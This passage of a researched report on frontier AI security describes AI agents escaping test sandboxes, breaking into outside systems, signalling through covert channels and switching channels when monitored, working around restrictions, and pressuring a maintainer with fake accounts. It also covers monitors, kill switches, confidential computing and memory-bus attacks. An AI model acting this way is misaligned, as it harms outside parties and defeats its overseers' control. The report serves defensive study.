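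Other critics blamed the sandbox. *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* (程, 2026) reports that an OpenAI security engineer complained of getting five to ten comments on every post asking why the company couldn't secure a sandbox or simply disconnect its models from the internet. The criticism is fair, because OpenAI let a single service connect supposedly isolated tests to the outside world. But the sandbox's design doesn't explain why staff let the run continue on June 27, when they already knew how the agents were using that service. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded faster to some early signals and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

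### The repairs and the failures they address

| What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|
| A trusted service gave isolated tests an indirect route to the internet | Block outbound traffic by default and remove Artifactory from the test environment |
| Agents took control of machines beneath their containers | Run high-risk code in more strongly isolated virtual machines |
| Flaws in one service were enough to defeat the network controls | Put independent controls around each sandbox and around the whole cluster |
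| Checkpoints of the main model were still available for research | Lock them in restricted storage and remove other copies |
| OpenAI had not found the gaps in its isolation | Use its own models to attack the environment regularly |
| Staff let a suspicious run continue | Pause the activity unless staff can rule out a real breach within 30 minutes |

Blocking outbound traffic by default means that administrators list the few destinations a test needs and the network rejects everything else, including traffic over routes that nobody thought to forbid. But every permitted service can still become a way out, so OpenAI is also restricting or replacing those services.

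Several controls protect much better than one only if they fail independently. If each of three independent controls has a 1 percent chance of failing, all three fail together one time in a million. If a flaw in a shared service disables all three, the chance that they fail together is still 1 percent. OpenAI therefore restricts network access at both the sandbox and the cluster, and tries to prevent a compromised workload from changing either set of restrictions.

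Locking checkpoints prevents researchers from running a dangerous model again in a weaker environment. By July 23, OpenAI had reported that it had shut down all workloads using the main model's family and locked the weights. On July 29, it found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family that was still in light use. A developer needs an accurate list of its checkpoints both to withdraw a model and to protect one from theft.

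OpenAI's attacks on its own repairs have already found problems. 程 reports that AI agents acting as attackers combined several flaws to escape from a virtual machine and run code on the computer hosting it. Agents on supposedly separate tasks also signalled each other through a processor's cache, and when OpenAI began monitoring that channel, the agents switched to shared storage. It is better to find these flaws in a test than during training, but the results also show that strong virtual machines are not enough.

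OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to much more of its research. It says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made this assessment. Staff had also received an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the run continue, so the 30-minute rule may matter more than the better monitor.

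OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) gives some idea of how much computing power and time these precautions take. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models use to generate their output. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold at publication.

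Testers can keep monitors on without distorting a test of dangerous abilities, because a monitor that only observes the model's actions doesn't change its score. They can turn off just the classifiers that block actions, which do affect the score. For the July tests, OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards, including a reviewer model that, in preliminary experiments, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

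### Other tests reached real systems

Anthropic and Meta had the same problem as OpenAI. After learning of the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched its records and found three cases in which Claude had entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, 程 reports. In July, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into a real website during a test and changed its database.

The UK AI Security Institute had an incident of its own that month, while testing models with live internet access and their cyber safeguards off. In August it disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken 19 unauthorized actions online in ten test runs. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

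The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This didn't make attacks less frequent, although the model often said when asked separately that attacking would be harmful. Telling a model which targets are off limits is therefore a poor substitute for blocking its access to them. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell whether they would behave as well outside a test.

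*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 9, 2026) describes further unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

These cases make it hard to treat the Hugging Face break-in as an isolated accident. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that by late September OpenAI had acknowledged dozens more incidents in which agents under test took unauthorized actions online. Some of these incidents affected government websites in the United States and Australia.

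### The September escape

OpenAI's August repairs failed within five weeks. On September 20, an agent in training was working on a search task using a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used that gap to send questions to a public chatbot.

The chatbot queries did far less damage than the July break-in, but they disproved part of OpenAI's safety case. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. Monitoring did detect the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

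Even good detection is of limited use if staff can't or don't act on it. The agent ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. That is five times the 30 minutes in the August rule.

Other escapes may have happened that month. According to Kahn, the research group Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had not responded to requests for comment.

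OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. It traced the cause of the escape and added blocks at two independent layers. On October 23 it announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

Models that will later search the web and operate websites still need to practise those skills. OpenAI therefore built a collection of web pages that they can search and browse offline. But stored pages can't reproduce everything a real website does, so models may learn less about the conditions in which customers will use them.

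### The 35-second halt

OpenAI also built a central system for stopping its models, which it describes in *Control Room*. The system tracks every research job that generates model output and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It works through the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers don't need to build a stop function into their own programs. 日本時事新聞 reports that the delay comes from temporarily stored permissions and that OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

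The system also stops model output if Control Room fails, so an attacker can't keep a model running just by crashing it. But a fault in Control Room could interrupt legitimate research, a risk OpenAI has accepted for its frontier models.

The 35 seconds don't include the time to notice a problem and decide what to do. In September, detection and the start of human review took up to 18 minutes. In July, detection alone took 11 days, so a faster stop would have made little difference. OpenAI now also stops a job automatically if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, which removes the human decision in the clearest cases.

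Research can still involve far more activity than people can review. OpenAI gives the example of a team of 10,000 agents that it used to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI can use its strongest defences against these agents, the sandbox and the network boundary, only during the research stage.

Before a public release, OpenAI employees try the model in their ordinary work, outside the sandbox, where it has access to the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI considers this a major change in risk and first requires tests of the model's alignment and of how easy it is to monitor. A model that misbehaves at this stage can reach the company's systems without escaping, so OpenAI has to rely more on the model's alignment, the remaining safeguards and staff who are prepared to stop it.

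## Protecting weights inside the hardware

Sandboxes and network controls can fail, and an intruder who takes over a server can usually read its memory. Encrypting disks and network links doesn't prevent this, because the weights are unencrypted while the model runs. Confidential computing addresses the problem by having the chips shield data while a program is using it. The leaders whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked it the fourth most important priority in AI security.

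### How a protected server gets the weights

Suppose a developer rents a server and wants to run its model there without giving the cloud company a chance to copy the weights.

The manufacturer first puts a secret key into each processor at the factory, for example by burning a pattern of tiny fuses. Software can't read the key, but the chip can use it to sign messages, and anyone can check the signatures using the manufacturer's certificates.

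When the server starts, it computes a hash, called a measurement, of each piece of software before running it, beginning with the firmware. Malicious firmware has a different measurement from the genuine version, so this step can expose it. The processor then creates a protected virtual machine and encrypts its memory with keys that the rest of the computer never has. Intel's version of this technology is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

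The next step is attestation. The developer runs a key server on a machine it already trusts, and this server sends the protected virtual machine a random number. The processor returns a signed statement containing the number and the measurements. The random number proves that the statement is new. Nvidia's accelerators produce a similar signed statement. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted session only after these statements pass the checks.

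The key server compares the measurements with a list of approved software. If they match, it sends the key that decrypts the weights, in a form that only the protected virtual machine can read. If someone has added a line to the inference program that copies the weights to a file, the measurements don't match and the key server sends nothing.

The virtual machine can now decrypt the weights and pass them to the GPU over an encrypted connection. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) and *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) report that the weights are unencrypted in the GPU's own memory and that the chip only blocks unauthorized access to them. Asad and Grunseid describe this memory as encrypted, but that is less plausible, because decrypting the weights for every token would slow the GPU, and Yin and Wang found that its memory still ran at 91 percent of normal speed. A large model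 also occupies several GPUs, so Nvidia's newest chips encrypt the traffic between them.

Attestation can protect a model's safeguards as well as its weights. The developer can include its classifiers and monitors in the approved software, and have that software verify that the weights match the checkpoint that passed the safety tests. A customer could then run a closed model in its own building, and the developer wouldn't have to rely on the customer to leave the safeguards on.

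### Whom the developer still has to trust

With confidential computing, the developer no longer has to trust the cloud company's administrators, its operating system or its other tenants to keep the weights secret. The same protection applies against an AI agent that takes over the host machine, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The cloud company can still switch the server off, because confidential computing doesn't protect availability.

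The developer still has to trust the chip makers, because anyone who can use their signing keys can make a fake chip look genuine. It also has to trust its own staff who run the key server and approve the software, and whoever guards the building.

Protecting weights is harder when a model runs on many GPUs. Yin and Wang studied a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, which the operator can divide among tenants. A tenant can verify its processor and GPUs, but not the software that set up the links between the GPUs or the tables that control where their traffic can go. Nvidia's encryption also doesn't extend beyond this local network. Jain and colleagues point out that traffic between racks travels over other networks without it, and that one unprotected machine in a cluster breaks the protection for the whole model.

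### Products and slowdowns

Developers can already rent this technology. Google Cloud offers protected virtual machines with Nvidia's H100 GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). Gekker and colleagues report that OpenAI is working with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon, to bring confidential computing to the servers that handle customer requests. Most of this work covers inference, although training clusters hold equally valuable checkpoints. Jain and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that most inference still ran without such protection, which they attribute to the slowdown it causes.

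How large the slowdown is depends mainly on the software.

| Source | What the test ran | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Studies from 2024 and 2025 cited by Jain and colleagues | Inference on several kinds of protected hardware | About 10–20% |
| Yin and Wang, May 2026 | Inference on one B300 GPU, default settings | 13–27% |
| Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 | Inference on one B200 GPU, default settings | 34–39% |
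| Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 | Inference on four B200 GPUs, tuned software | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 | Inference on eight B200 GPUs, tuned software | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 | Training on eight B200 GPUs | 10–13% |

A service that needs 10,000 accelerators would have to buy about 310 more to offset a 3 percent loss. Few companies would accept a 35 percent loss, which would require buying about 5,400 more.

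Protected mode hardly slows the arithmetic. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, at 99.8 percent of normal speed. The delay comes from communication between the processor and the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that each command to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer in protected mode. In one test the processor sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Programmers can avoid most of this delay by bundling the commands. Yin and Wang recovered 57 percent of the lost speed in one test by changing a single scheduling setting.

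Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai and Yin and Wang at Phala, which makes software for confidential computing, so both teams have a reason to show that the slowdown is manageable. Yin and Wang also ran most of their tests only once. But both teams traced the slowdown to communication and published unflattering results for default settings. Faster chips may make the slowdown worse, because they speed up everything except the encrypted connection. The same software lost about 10 percent of its speed on a slower server GPU, the RTX Pro 6000, and 26 percent on the much faster B300.

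Secrecy also makes a protected server harder to run. Nvidia disables detailed performance-measuring tools in protected mode because they could leak data. Gekker and colleagues add that companies are unsure how to investigate a security incident when they can't look inside the protected memory.

### Attacks on the memory bus

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* notes that commercial confidential computing products exclude physical attacks from their threat models. This is a large exception, and in 2025 researchers showed how cheap such attacks had become. In all three attacks below, they placed a small circuit board between the processor and its memory.

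| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | Access | Protection defeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Limited access to the motherboard | Intel SGX and AMD SEV |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Physical access to the server | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Physical access and a modified operating system | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

Intel's SGX protects individual programs instead of whole virtual machines. The Battering RAM attack quietly redirects memory signals to reach protected data, according to KU Leuven, the university of some of its discoverers. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes WireTap as passive: it only listens. WireTap extracts the key that signs SGX's attestations.

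TEE.fail matters most for AI because it works on the newer servers that protect whole virtual machines. An attacker can complete it in about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). The attack exploits memory encryption that produces the same result whenever the processor writes the same data to the same address. Someone watching the memory traffic can therefore learn to recognize values without decrypting them. Intel adopted this kind of encryption when it raised the memory it could protect from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

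In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used this weakness to extract an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine. With it, they could sign false statements for any computer. They also presented another machine's Nvidia attestation as their own and ran GPU programs without protection, while every check passed. The systems they broke included dstack, the software Yin and Wang used to launch their protected machines.

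The attack succeeds without reading GPU memory because Nvidia's protection depends on the host processor's. The researchers told SecurityWeek that protected virtual machines are the "trust anchor" for Nvidia's system, and the SL5 draft says Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host processor to isolate memory and verify code.

Machines other than the servers a model's owner rents can also put its weights at risk. A thief could extract an attestation key from a second-hand machine and use it to forge an attestation for an ordinary computer. If the key server accepts any genuine Intel processor, it would then send the thief the key that decrypts the weights. The thief would still need to reach the key server and get a copy of the encrypted weights, but could then decrypt them.

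The chip makers don't plan to fix this soon. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel (2025) gives the same reason for not issuing a formal vulnerability notice for WireTap and Battering RAM, but says an optional mode on newer processors can provide more protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Chuang and colleagues report that, for TEE.fail, Intel has indicated it can't repair the memory encryption of current processors with an update.

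A developer can reduce the risk by setting its key server to accept only specific processors known to be in a secure building. Services that ran protected programs on strangers' computers began adopting such checks after Chuang and colleagues reported the flaw. The checks make a key from a second-hand machine useless, but they still require trusting the data centre's staff. Researchers at KU Leuven list maintenance workers and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes to a server, and say that Battering RAM leaves no trace. An OC1 amateur could afford the equipment for all three attacks, so the main obstacle is getting physical access to the machine.

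### Leaks through approved code

Attestation proves which program is running but not that the program is safe. If a developer had approved one of the malicious LiteLLM releases, a protected server would have run it and produced a valid attestation.

Pieces of code that are safe on their own can also leak secrets when an attacker combines them. Suppose the approved software includes one operation that copies a table of numbers and another that sends results to the host. An intruder who controls the host could use the first to copy the weights and the second to send the copy to the host. The SL5 draft calls this a composition attack and says current products have no mechanism to prevent it.

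The draft suggests two remedies. Firmware on the accelerator could check that operations run only in an approved order. Or engineers could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that no combination of these leaks data. The second remedy doesn't require the chip maker's help but may make the software more complex. The draft leaves open whether either one would work for training, fine-tuning and research into a model's internal workings, where scientists constantly change the code, so a physical bandwidth cap remains useful as a backstop.

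### Accelerators that control their own memory

Under the SL5 draft, developers would no longer have to trust the host processor. An accelerator that meets the draft's requirements would have its own identity key, check its own firmware at start-up and control which parts of its memory the host can access. The host couldn't override those restrictions even with full administrator rights.

Data would arrive encrypted from its source. The accelerator would cut off the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting the data. It would then encrypt the result before restoring access and returning it. A key stolen from the processor with an attack like TEE.fail would be useless against this design, because the key server would rely on the accelerator's attestation instead of the processor's.

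A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC works broadly this way. The accelerator controls isolation, and firmware attests to the order of operations. But the accelerator still has to use unencrypted numbers internally, so a physical attacker could target the chip itself. Under the draft, the computing cores and memory would therefore have tamper protection, which might erase secret data when it detects an intrusion. Developers would also test a sample of new accelerators to confirm that these features work. Such tests might not reveal a backdoor added during manufacturing, so chip makers would also guard against tampering throughout design and production.

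### A secure weight module

Gekker and colleagues describe a more radical proposal, a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the computing with them. Banks already protect cryptographic keys with a similar device, called a hardware security module. The keys never leave the module, which performs only a few fixed operations with them.

A secure weight module would likewise accept a prompt and return an answer, with no command for reading the weights. It would have no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions for an intruder to exploit. By contrast, ordinary confidential computing depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one can expose the weights. The module would store the weights in write-once memory. A separate area would hold prompts, intermediate results and answers, and fixed connections would prevent weights from moving into it. An independent monitor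 would raise an alarm if the chip did anything unexpected.

The difficulty is scale. A bank's module contains a fairly simple cryptographic chip, while this one would need to contain the equivalent of a full GPU and still resist attacks by a state with a well-equipped laboratory. Gekker and colleagues set a target of less than 10 percent loss of speed, but nobody has built the complete device, so the actual loss hasn't been measured.

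The module would also have to limit what its answers reveal. It could return only the most likely tokens and hide the model's reasoning, or add a little noise. Decades of research have shown which operations a bank's module can perform without exposing its keys, but nobody has done the equivalent work for language models. A customer could still distil the model from its answers.

The design covers only finished models, so copies used in training and research would need other protection. It could also interfere with safety monitoring. The designers would have to build activation probes into the module, for example, or give outside probes access to the activations inside it. Either choice makes the module more complicated and therefore harder to verify.

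### Scrambling the memory layout

CloakLM, software developed by Jain and colleagues, needs no new hardware. It protects against attackers who can capture raw data from a GPU's memory or its connection to the processor, but who don't control the server's software.

Such data is normally easy to interpret, because programs store a model's layers in large unbroken blocks and load them in order. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters their contents across the GPU's memory in 2-megabyte pieces. It also floods the connection with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying data through it. The model still runs normally because the GPU keeps a map of where each piece is.

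The researchers tried to rebuild models from captured memory by testing different orders of the pieces. Without CloakLM, they could reconstruct up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours. With it, they couldn't reconstruct even 64 megabytes in the same time. Because of the extra traffic, copying 48 gigabytes also took more than 8 minutes instead of about 45 seconds.

CloakLM had no measurable effect on the speed of answers from models with 8 to 30 billion weights. Loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte, plus about 1.5 seconds per GPU for the scattering. At that rate a 1-terabyte model would take an extra 18 minutes to load over a single connection, though a model that large would normally load over many connections at once.

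These results show that CloakLM defeats a fairly simple attacker. A better one might use statistical similarities between pieces to work out which belong together, instead of trying different orders. An intruder could also steal the map and put the model back together. The map is small, because a terabyte divided into 2-megabyte pieces has 500,000 pieces, and listing their order takes little more than a megabyte. The test of an attacker listening to the connection was weaker still, because the researchers simulated the equipment and used a small image classifier instead of a language model. They acknowledge that determined attackers may find a way around CloakLM, and say they want to make theft harder rather than impossible.

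Jain and colleagues present CloakLM as a complement to confidential computing because it scrambles the weights that Nvidia's protected mode leaves unencrypted. But they didn't test the two together, and the combination could be slow. In Yin and Wang's tests, confidential computing cut the capacity of the connection between processor and GPU to about a fifth of normal, which leaves much less room for CloakLM's meaningless traffic.

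### Attacks that remain and the time new chips take

None of these measures helps if the weights were already unsafe when they reached the protected server. If poisoned training data had put a backdoor in the model, the hardware would protect the backdoor along with everything else. It also can't detect whether someone falsified the test results that led the developer to approve the model.

Hardware protection also does not prevent misuse through the normal interface. A customer who tricks the model into giving dangerous advice, a company that distils it through thousands of accounts and a criminal with a stolen API key all send requests that the server is supposed to answer. The developer still needs classifiers, account controls and monitoring to stop them.

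Chips that protect weights better will take years to develop. The SL5 draft says that developers have to involve chip makers while a new accelerator's basic design is still open, because nobody can add these features later. It leaves open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time for its goal of 2028 or 2029. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against the strongest states would take 18 months to four years to develop. Work that began in December 2026 would finish between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and a complete secure weight module would probably take longer.

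## What each security level requires in practice

Besides using better chips, a company has to decide where it keeps a model's weights, who may use them, what code may read them and who monitors them. For each security level, RAND drew up a benchmark that lists the minimum measures a system would need to meet that level's goal. Each benchmark includes all the measures from the levels below it. RAND intends the benchmarks as a guide for security teams, not as a standard for inspectors, and warns that extra spending in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. For example, a bribed employee can still steal the weights of a company with excellent network security.

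| | SL2 | SL3 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights may be | On servers, never on laptops | In a few central stores | On an isolated network or in sealed modules |
| Who can reach them | The whole development team that needs them | At most 100 people through a capped connection, 50 in an isolated room and 20 who can make copies | Nobody alone |
| Approval | Login with a hardware key | Two people for changes to sensitive code; several, including an executive, for a new copy | Several people for any data that leaves the isolated network |
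| Software | Security staff review each new supplier | A full inventory, with as little outside code as possible near the weights | Built in-house or by an extremely reliable source |
| Monitoring | Logs that nobody can edit | People and programs look for unusual activity | Frequent inspection of every device, for example weekly |
| Attack exercises | An accredited outside firm | An elite outside team with employee logins and source code | An in-house team also searches for zero-days |
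| Independent layers of defence | None specified | Two | Eight |

### SL2: good practice without gaps

Well-run technology companies already use most SL2 measures. The hard part is applying them to every system, because an attacker can get in through a single forgotten server. Researchers may still copy the weights between servers, but the company must either block copies that break its rules or regularly search its network for them. Thiergart said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which would fall short of SL2.

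Anyone who handles the weights, or code that can read them, logs in with a hardware key. This small device answers a challenge from the genuine site with a cryptographic signature, so an employee who lands on a fake login page has nothing useful to give away. RAND suggests asking for the key again if more than about a minute has passed since the last check. The security team also sends staff fake phishing messages to find out who needs more training, and keeps someone on call at all hours.

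SL2 allows 7 days for security updates on staff devices and 21 days on production systems. These deadlines date from 2024, and three weeks is now a long time to leave a known flaw open because a cheap open-weight model can turn a published fix into a working attack. SL3 shortens the deadlines for critical updates to 2 and 7 days, respectively. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a guide for organizations that build AI systems of any kind, also includes tracking and destroying discarded hardware, which may still hold weights.

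### SL3: limiting what employees can copy

SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders, so even trusted researchers can't simply open the weights file. RAND describes three ways they can still do their work.

One way to limit access to a model's weights is to have researchers use a small set of functions that the security team has checked. One function could run a researcher's input through the model and return the result, while another could return the corrections needed for fine-tuning. The team has to consider what happens when someone uses a function many times. Even a function that returns only one weight is a risk, because a program could call it a trillion times and copy the whole model.

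Another option is to let researchers run any code on a server with capped output. RAND suggests 1 gigabyte a month for each of at most 50 accounts. Suppose the model takes up 1 terabyte at 16 bits per weight. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief would copy only 4 bits of each weight, which here comes to 250 gigabytes. One dishonest researcher would need almost 21 years to copy that much. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need five months, or about six weeks with the 1.15-bit compression that Brown and colleagues achieved on a small model.

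RAND also gives a much tighter example limit for the same kind of server, with total output below 1 percent of the weights' size per year. For this model, the limit would be 10 gigabytes a year, which 50 researchers using their full quotas would reach in six days. The two examples are incompatible, and the later results on compression favour the tighter one.

The third option is an isolated room where engineers can run any code and see unlimited output. The computers have no network connection or working USB ports, and nobody may carry a storage device in or out. This option gives researchers the most flexibility but is the hardest to provide to many people. Many current research tools would need changes under any of these options because they give users full access to the weights. RAND's examples include popular software for debugging and for interpretability, the study of a model's internal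 workings.

SL3 also requires two people to approve changes to sensitive code, with no "force submit" command or other way around the rule. In the second attack on LiteLLM, the intruder satisfied a similar rule with two stolen identities. RAND's SL4 benchmark makes this harder by requiring a wait of at least 24 hours for changes to the code that handles weights, so an intruder can't propose and approve a change overnight.

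The company runs background checks on all employees and screens those with access to the weights every six months. It also trains staff to report worrying behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that people had noticed something concerning before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases. Reports from colleagues can therefore help, but the company can't rely on them alone.

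RAND recommends that the security team make up at least 5 percent of the company's staff and have at least about two dozen people. The team maintains two layers of defence, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. Outside testers attack each layer separately, and RAND counts the failure of either one as a failure of the whole system.

At SL4, the company no longer relies on software alone for its most important protections. Hardware limits the total data leaving the protected area to a small share of the weights' size, such as 5 percent a year. Only approved applications may run on devices with access to the weights. RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail the approval review because they depend on so many other packages, so companies would have to invest heavily in securing them or build their own.

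### The SL5 draft and its isolated network

In 2024 RAND said nobody could reach SL5 yet. The SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart co-leads, is trying to make it possible. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes it as a non-profit project that brings together AI companies, chip providers, data-centre operators and national security leaders. It published the first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. The draft's acknowledgements name senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, though they don't necessarily endorse every requirement.

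The draft assumes an OC5 attacker, who has about 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion, and the use of infrastructure and access that a government has built up over decades. Each company decides which of its models are dangerous enough to need protection from such an attacker. The draft also covers the models' inputs and outputs, and research and software that could help a rival build a similar model.

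The requirements are additions to NIST's general catalogue of security controls, so a company that already follows the catalogue can see what is new. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare. A complete SL5 programme would also include most of the controls in existing US government standards for highly sensitive systems.

The SL5 network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network, though it can span several sites. Researchers develop and use models on it. It contains the weight enclaves, which are for work that has to read the weights directly, such as training, inference and interpretability. Each enclave stays in one building, and no network cable connects it directly to another enclave. Encrypted links may join other parts of the network in different buildings. Each link uses two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that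 a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

An enclave's limit on outbound data can hinder research, so the task force suggests ways to send less. Software in the enclave could remove a model's reasoning before releasing its answer, or combine many results into a summary. The strongest model could also write only a high-level plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside the enclave would carry out. Removing the reasoning would make safety monitoring harder, because any monitor that reads it would have to run inside the enclave too.

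The network has no public-facing parts, so a company couldn't use it to sell access to a protected model. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a separate kind of SL5 building for running finished models. It would use data diodes, devices that physically restrict data to one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components work as designed. RAND says companies could build such centres today with proven technology. But their limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access would make them unsuitable for most customers, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

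### Shielded buildings

All equipment on the SL5 network would be in "Red Zones", modelled on the rooms where US officials handle their most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a complete enclosure that muffles speech. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and they must be shielded and permanently closed. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two locked doors that stops anyone from slipping in behind an authorized person. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned.

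Shielding is necessary because computers give off radio waves and disturb the power supply in ways that can reveal what they are doing. Racks that hold protected models would need 100 decibels of shielding across a wide range of frequencies, enough to cut a signal's power to one ten-billionth. The task force also mentions that an advanced model might control these emissions to communicate secretly. Cables that carry enclave traffic out of a Red Zone would run through hardened or alarmed conduits, even if the traffic is encrypted. The usual government rules require this only for unencrypted traffic.

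The task force hasn't settled several expensive details, including whether the racks need the full 100 decibels and whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. The draft allows a company's own security chief to certify its buildings, but leaves open whether that certificate would provide the same assurance as a government inspection.

### Five grades of vetting

The draft assigns every job to one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. Obligations and monitoring increase with each grade.

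| Grade | Obligations added | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Keep company information secret and accept monitoring | Background disclosure form, periodic criminal record checks and account audits |
| SenL-3 | Report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs | The same form, with closer monitoring |
| SenL-4 | Give notice of travel and follow two-person rules | Also interviews with the employee and their references |
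| SenL-5, for custodians of the weights | Follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after leaving | The same interviews, with intensive monitoring of work on protected systems |

The company would repeat the screening every 18 months for SenL-1 and every 13 months for SenL-5. At least one custodian would have to take part whenever two people approve an operation on the weights.

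Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two authorized people must be there at all times. Since every terminal on the SL5 network is in a Red Zone, an ordinary researcher would need either to be SenL-5 or to have a custodian escort them all day. A company with hundreds of researchers would therefore have to clear far more custodians than it needs to look after the weights, or employ many escorts. The task force may not have intended this, but it follows from the rules as written.

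Private vetting also has limits that a better questionnaire can't remove. The disclosure form is modeled on the one for US security clearances, but a company can check the answers only against sources that private firms may lawfully use. Such checks are weak protection against a state that trains an agent for years before the agent applies for a job. Privacy laws in Illinois and in California, where the industry is concentrated, may restrict the monitoring. The industry also recruits around the world, and the task force has yet to decide how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard.

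### Checks on suppliers

Under the draft, a company would list its suppliers, rank them by how critical their products are and assess them continuously. It would use its contracts to extend the security requirements to subcontractors, and would examine suppliers four or five steps up the supply chain. Technicians would inspect critical parts before use and periodically afterwards, using X-rays, electrical tests and materials analysis.

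The draft also recommends several suppliers for each critical component, to avoid a single point of failure. This is hard for AI accelerators, because few companies make the best ones. Where there are too few suppliers, the company has to compensate with other precautions. If it can't trust any available product, it may have to develop its own. The task force also mentions the US government's Trusted Foundry programme, a network of vetted chip manufacturers, but private companies can use it only if they work on government contracts.

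### An experiment at SL2 and at SL5

The times in this illustrative example are invented. A researcher wants to test whether a change in fine-tuning would stop the company's newest model from refusing harmless medical questions.

At SL2, the researcher logs in from home through an encrypted connection, touches a hardware key and copies the weights to a research server, which logs the copy. Writing the program takes a few hours. It crashes three times, but the researcher fixes each error within minutes. The experiment runs overnight, and the next morning the researcher posts the results in the team's chat.

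At SL5, the researcher goes to a secure office, leaves their phone outside and passes through the mantrap. A second authorized person must be in the room. The researcher can't look up an error message online, and can install a new package only after it passes screening. They spend the first day writing the program and trying it on a small model outside the enclave, which reveals two of the three errors. Reviewers spend the second day testing and signing the program.

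The third error appears on the third day, when the program first runs on the full model. The researcher can't fix it inside the enclave because the draft bans interactive coding there. The corrected program therefore goes back to the reviewers, who spend the fourth day on it. The experiment then runs overnight. On the fifth morning, the enclave releases a table of refusal rates instead of thousands of complete answers.

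Most of the extra time comes from reviewing new code. If the company had already approved a general fine-tuning program that reads its settings from a file, the researcher could change the settings without another review and might get the results almost as quickly as at SL2. Before approving the program, the reviewers would have to make sure that no combination of settings could leak the weights.

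### Misaligned AI is left for later

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* names three main open questions: whether private vetting is good enough, whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned data, and whether long-distance links can withstand attacks by a leading state. It also describes misaligned or compromised models as a distinct kind of insider, because they might sabotage research or copy themselves to outside systems. The task force says that defences against states largely cover this threat too, and leaves measures specific to misaligned AI to a later version.

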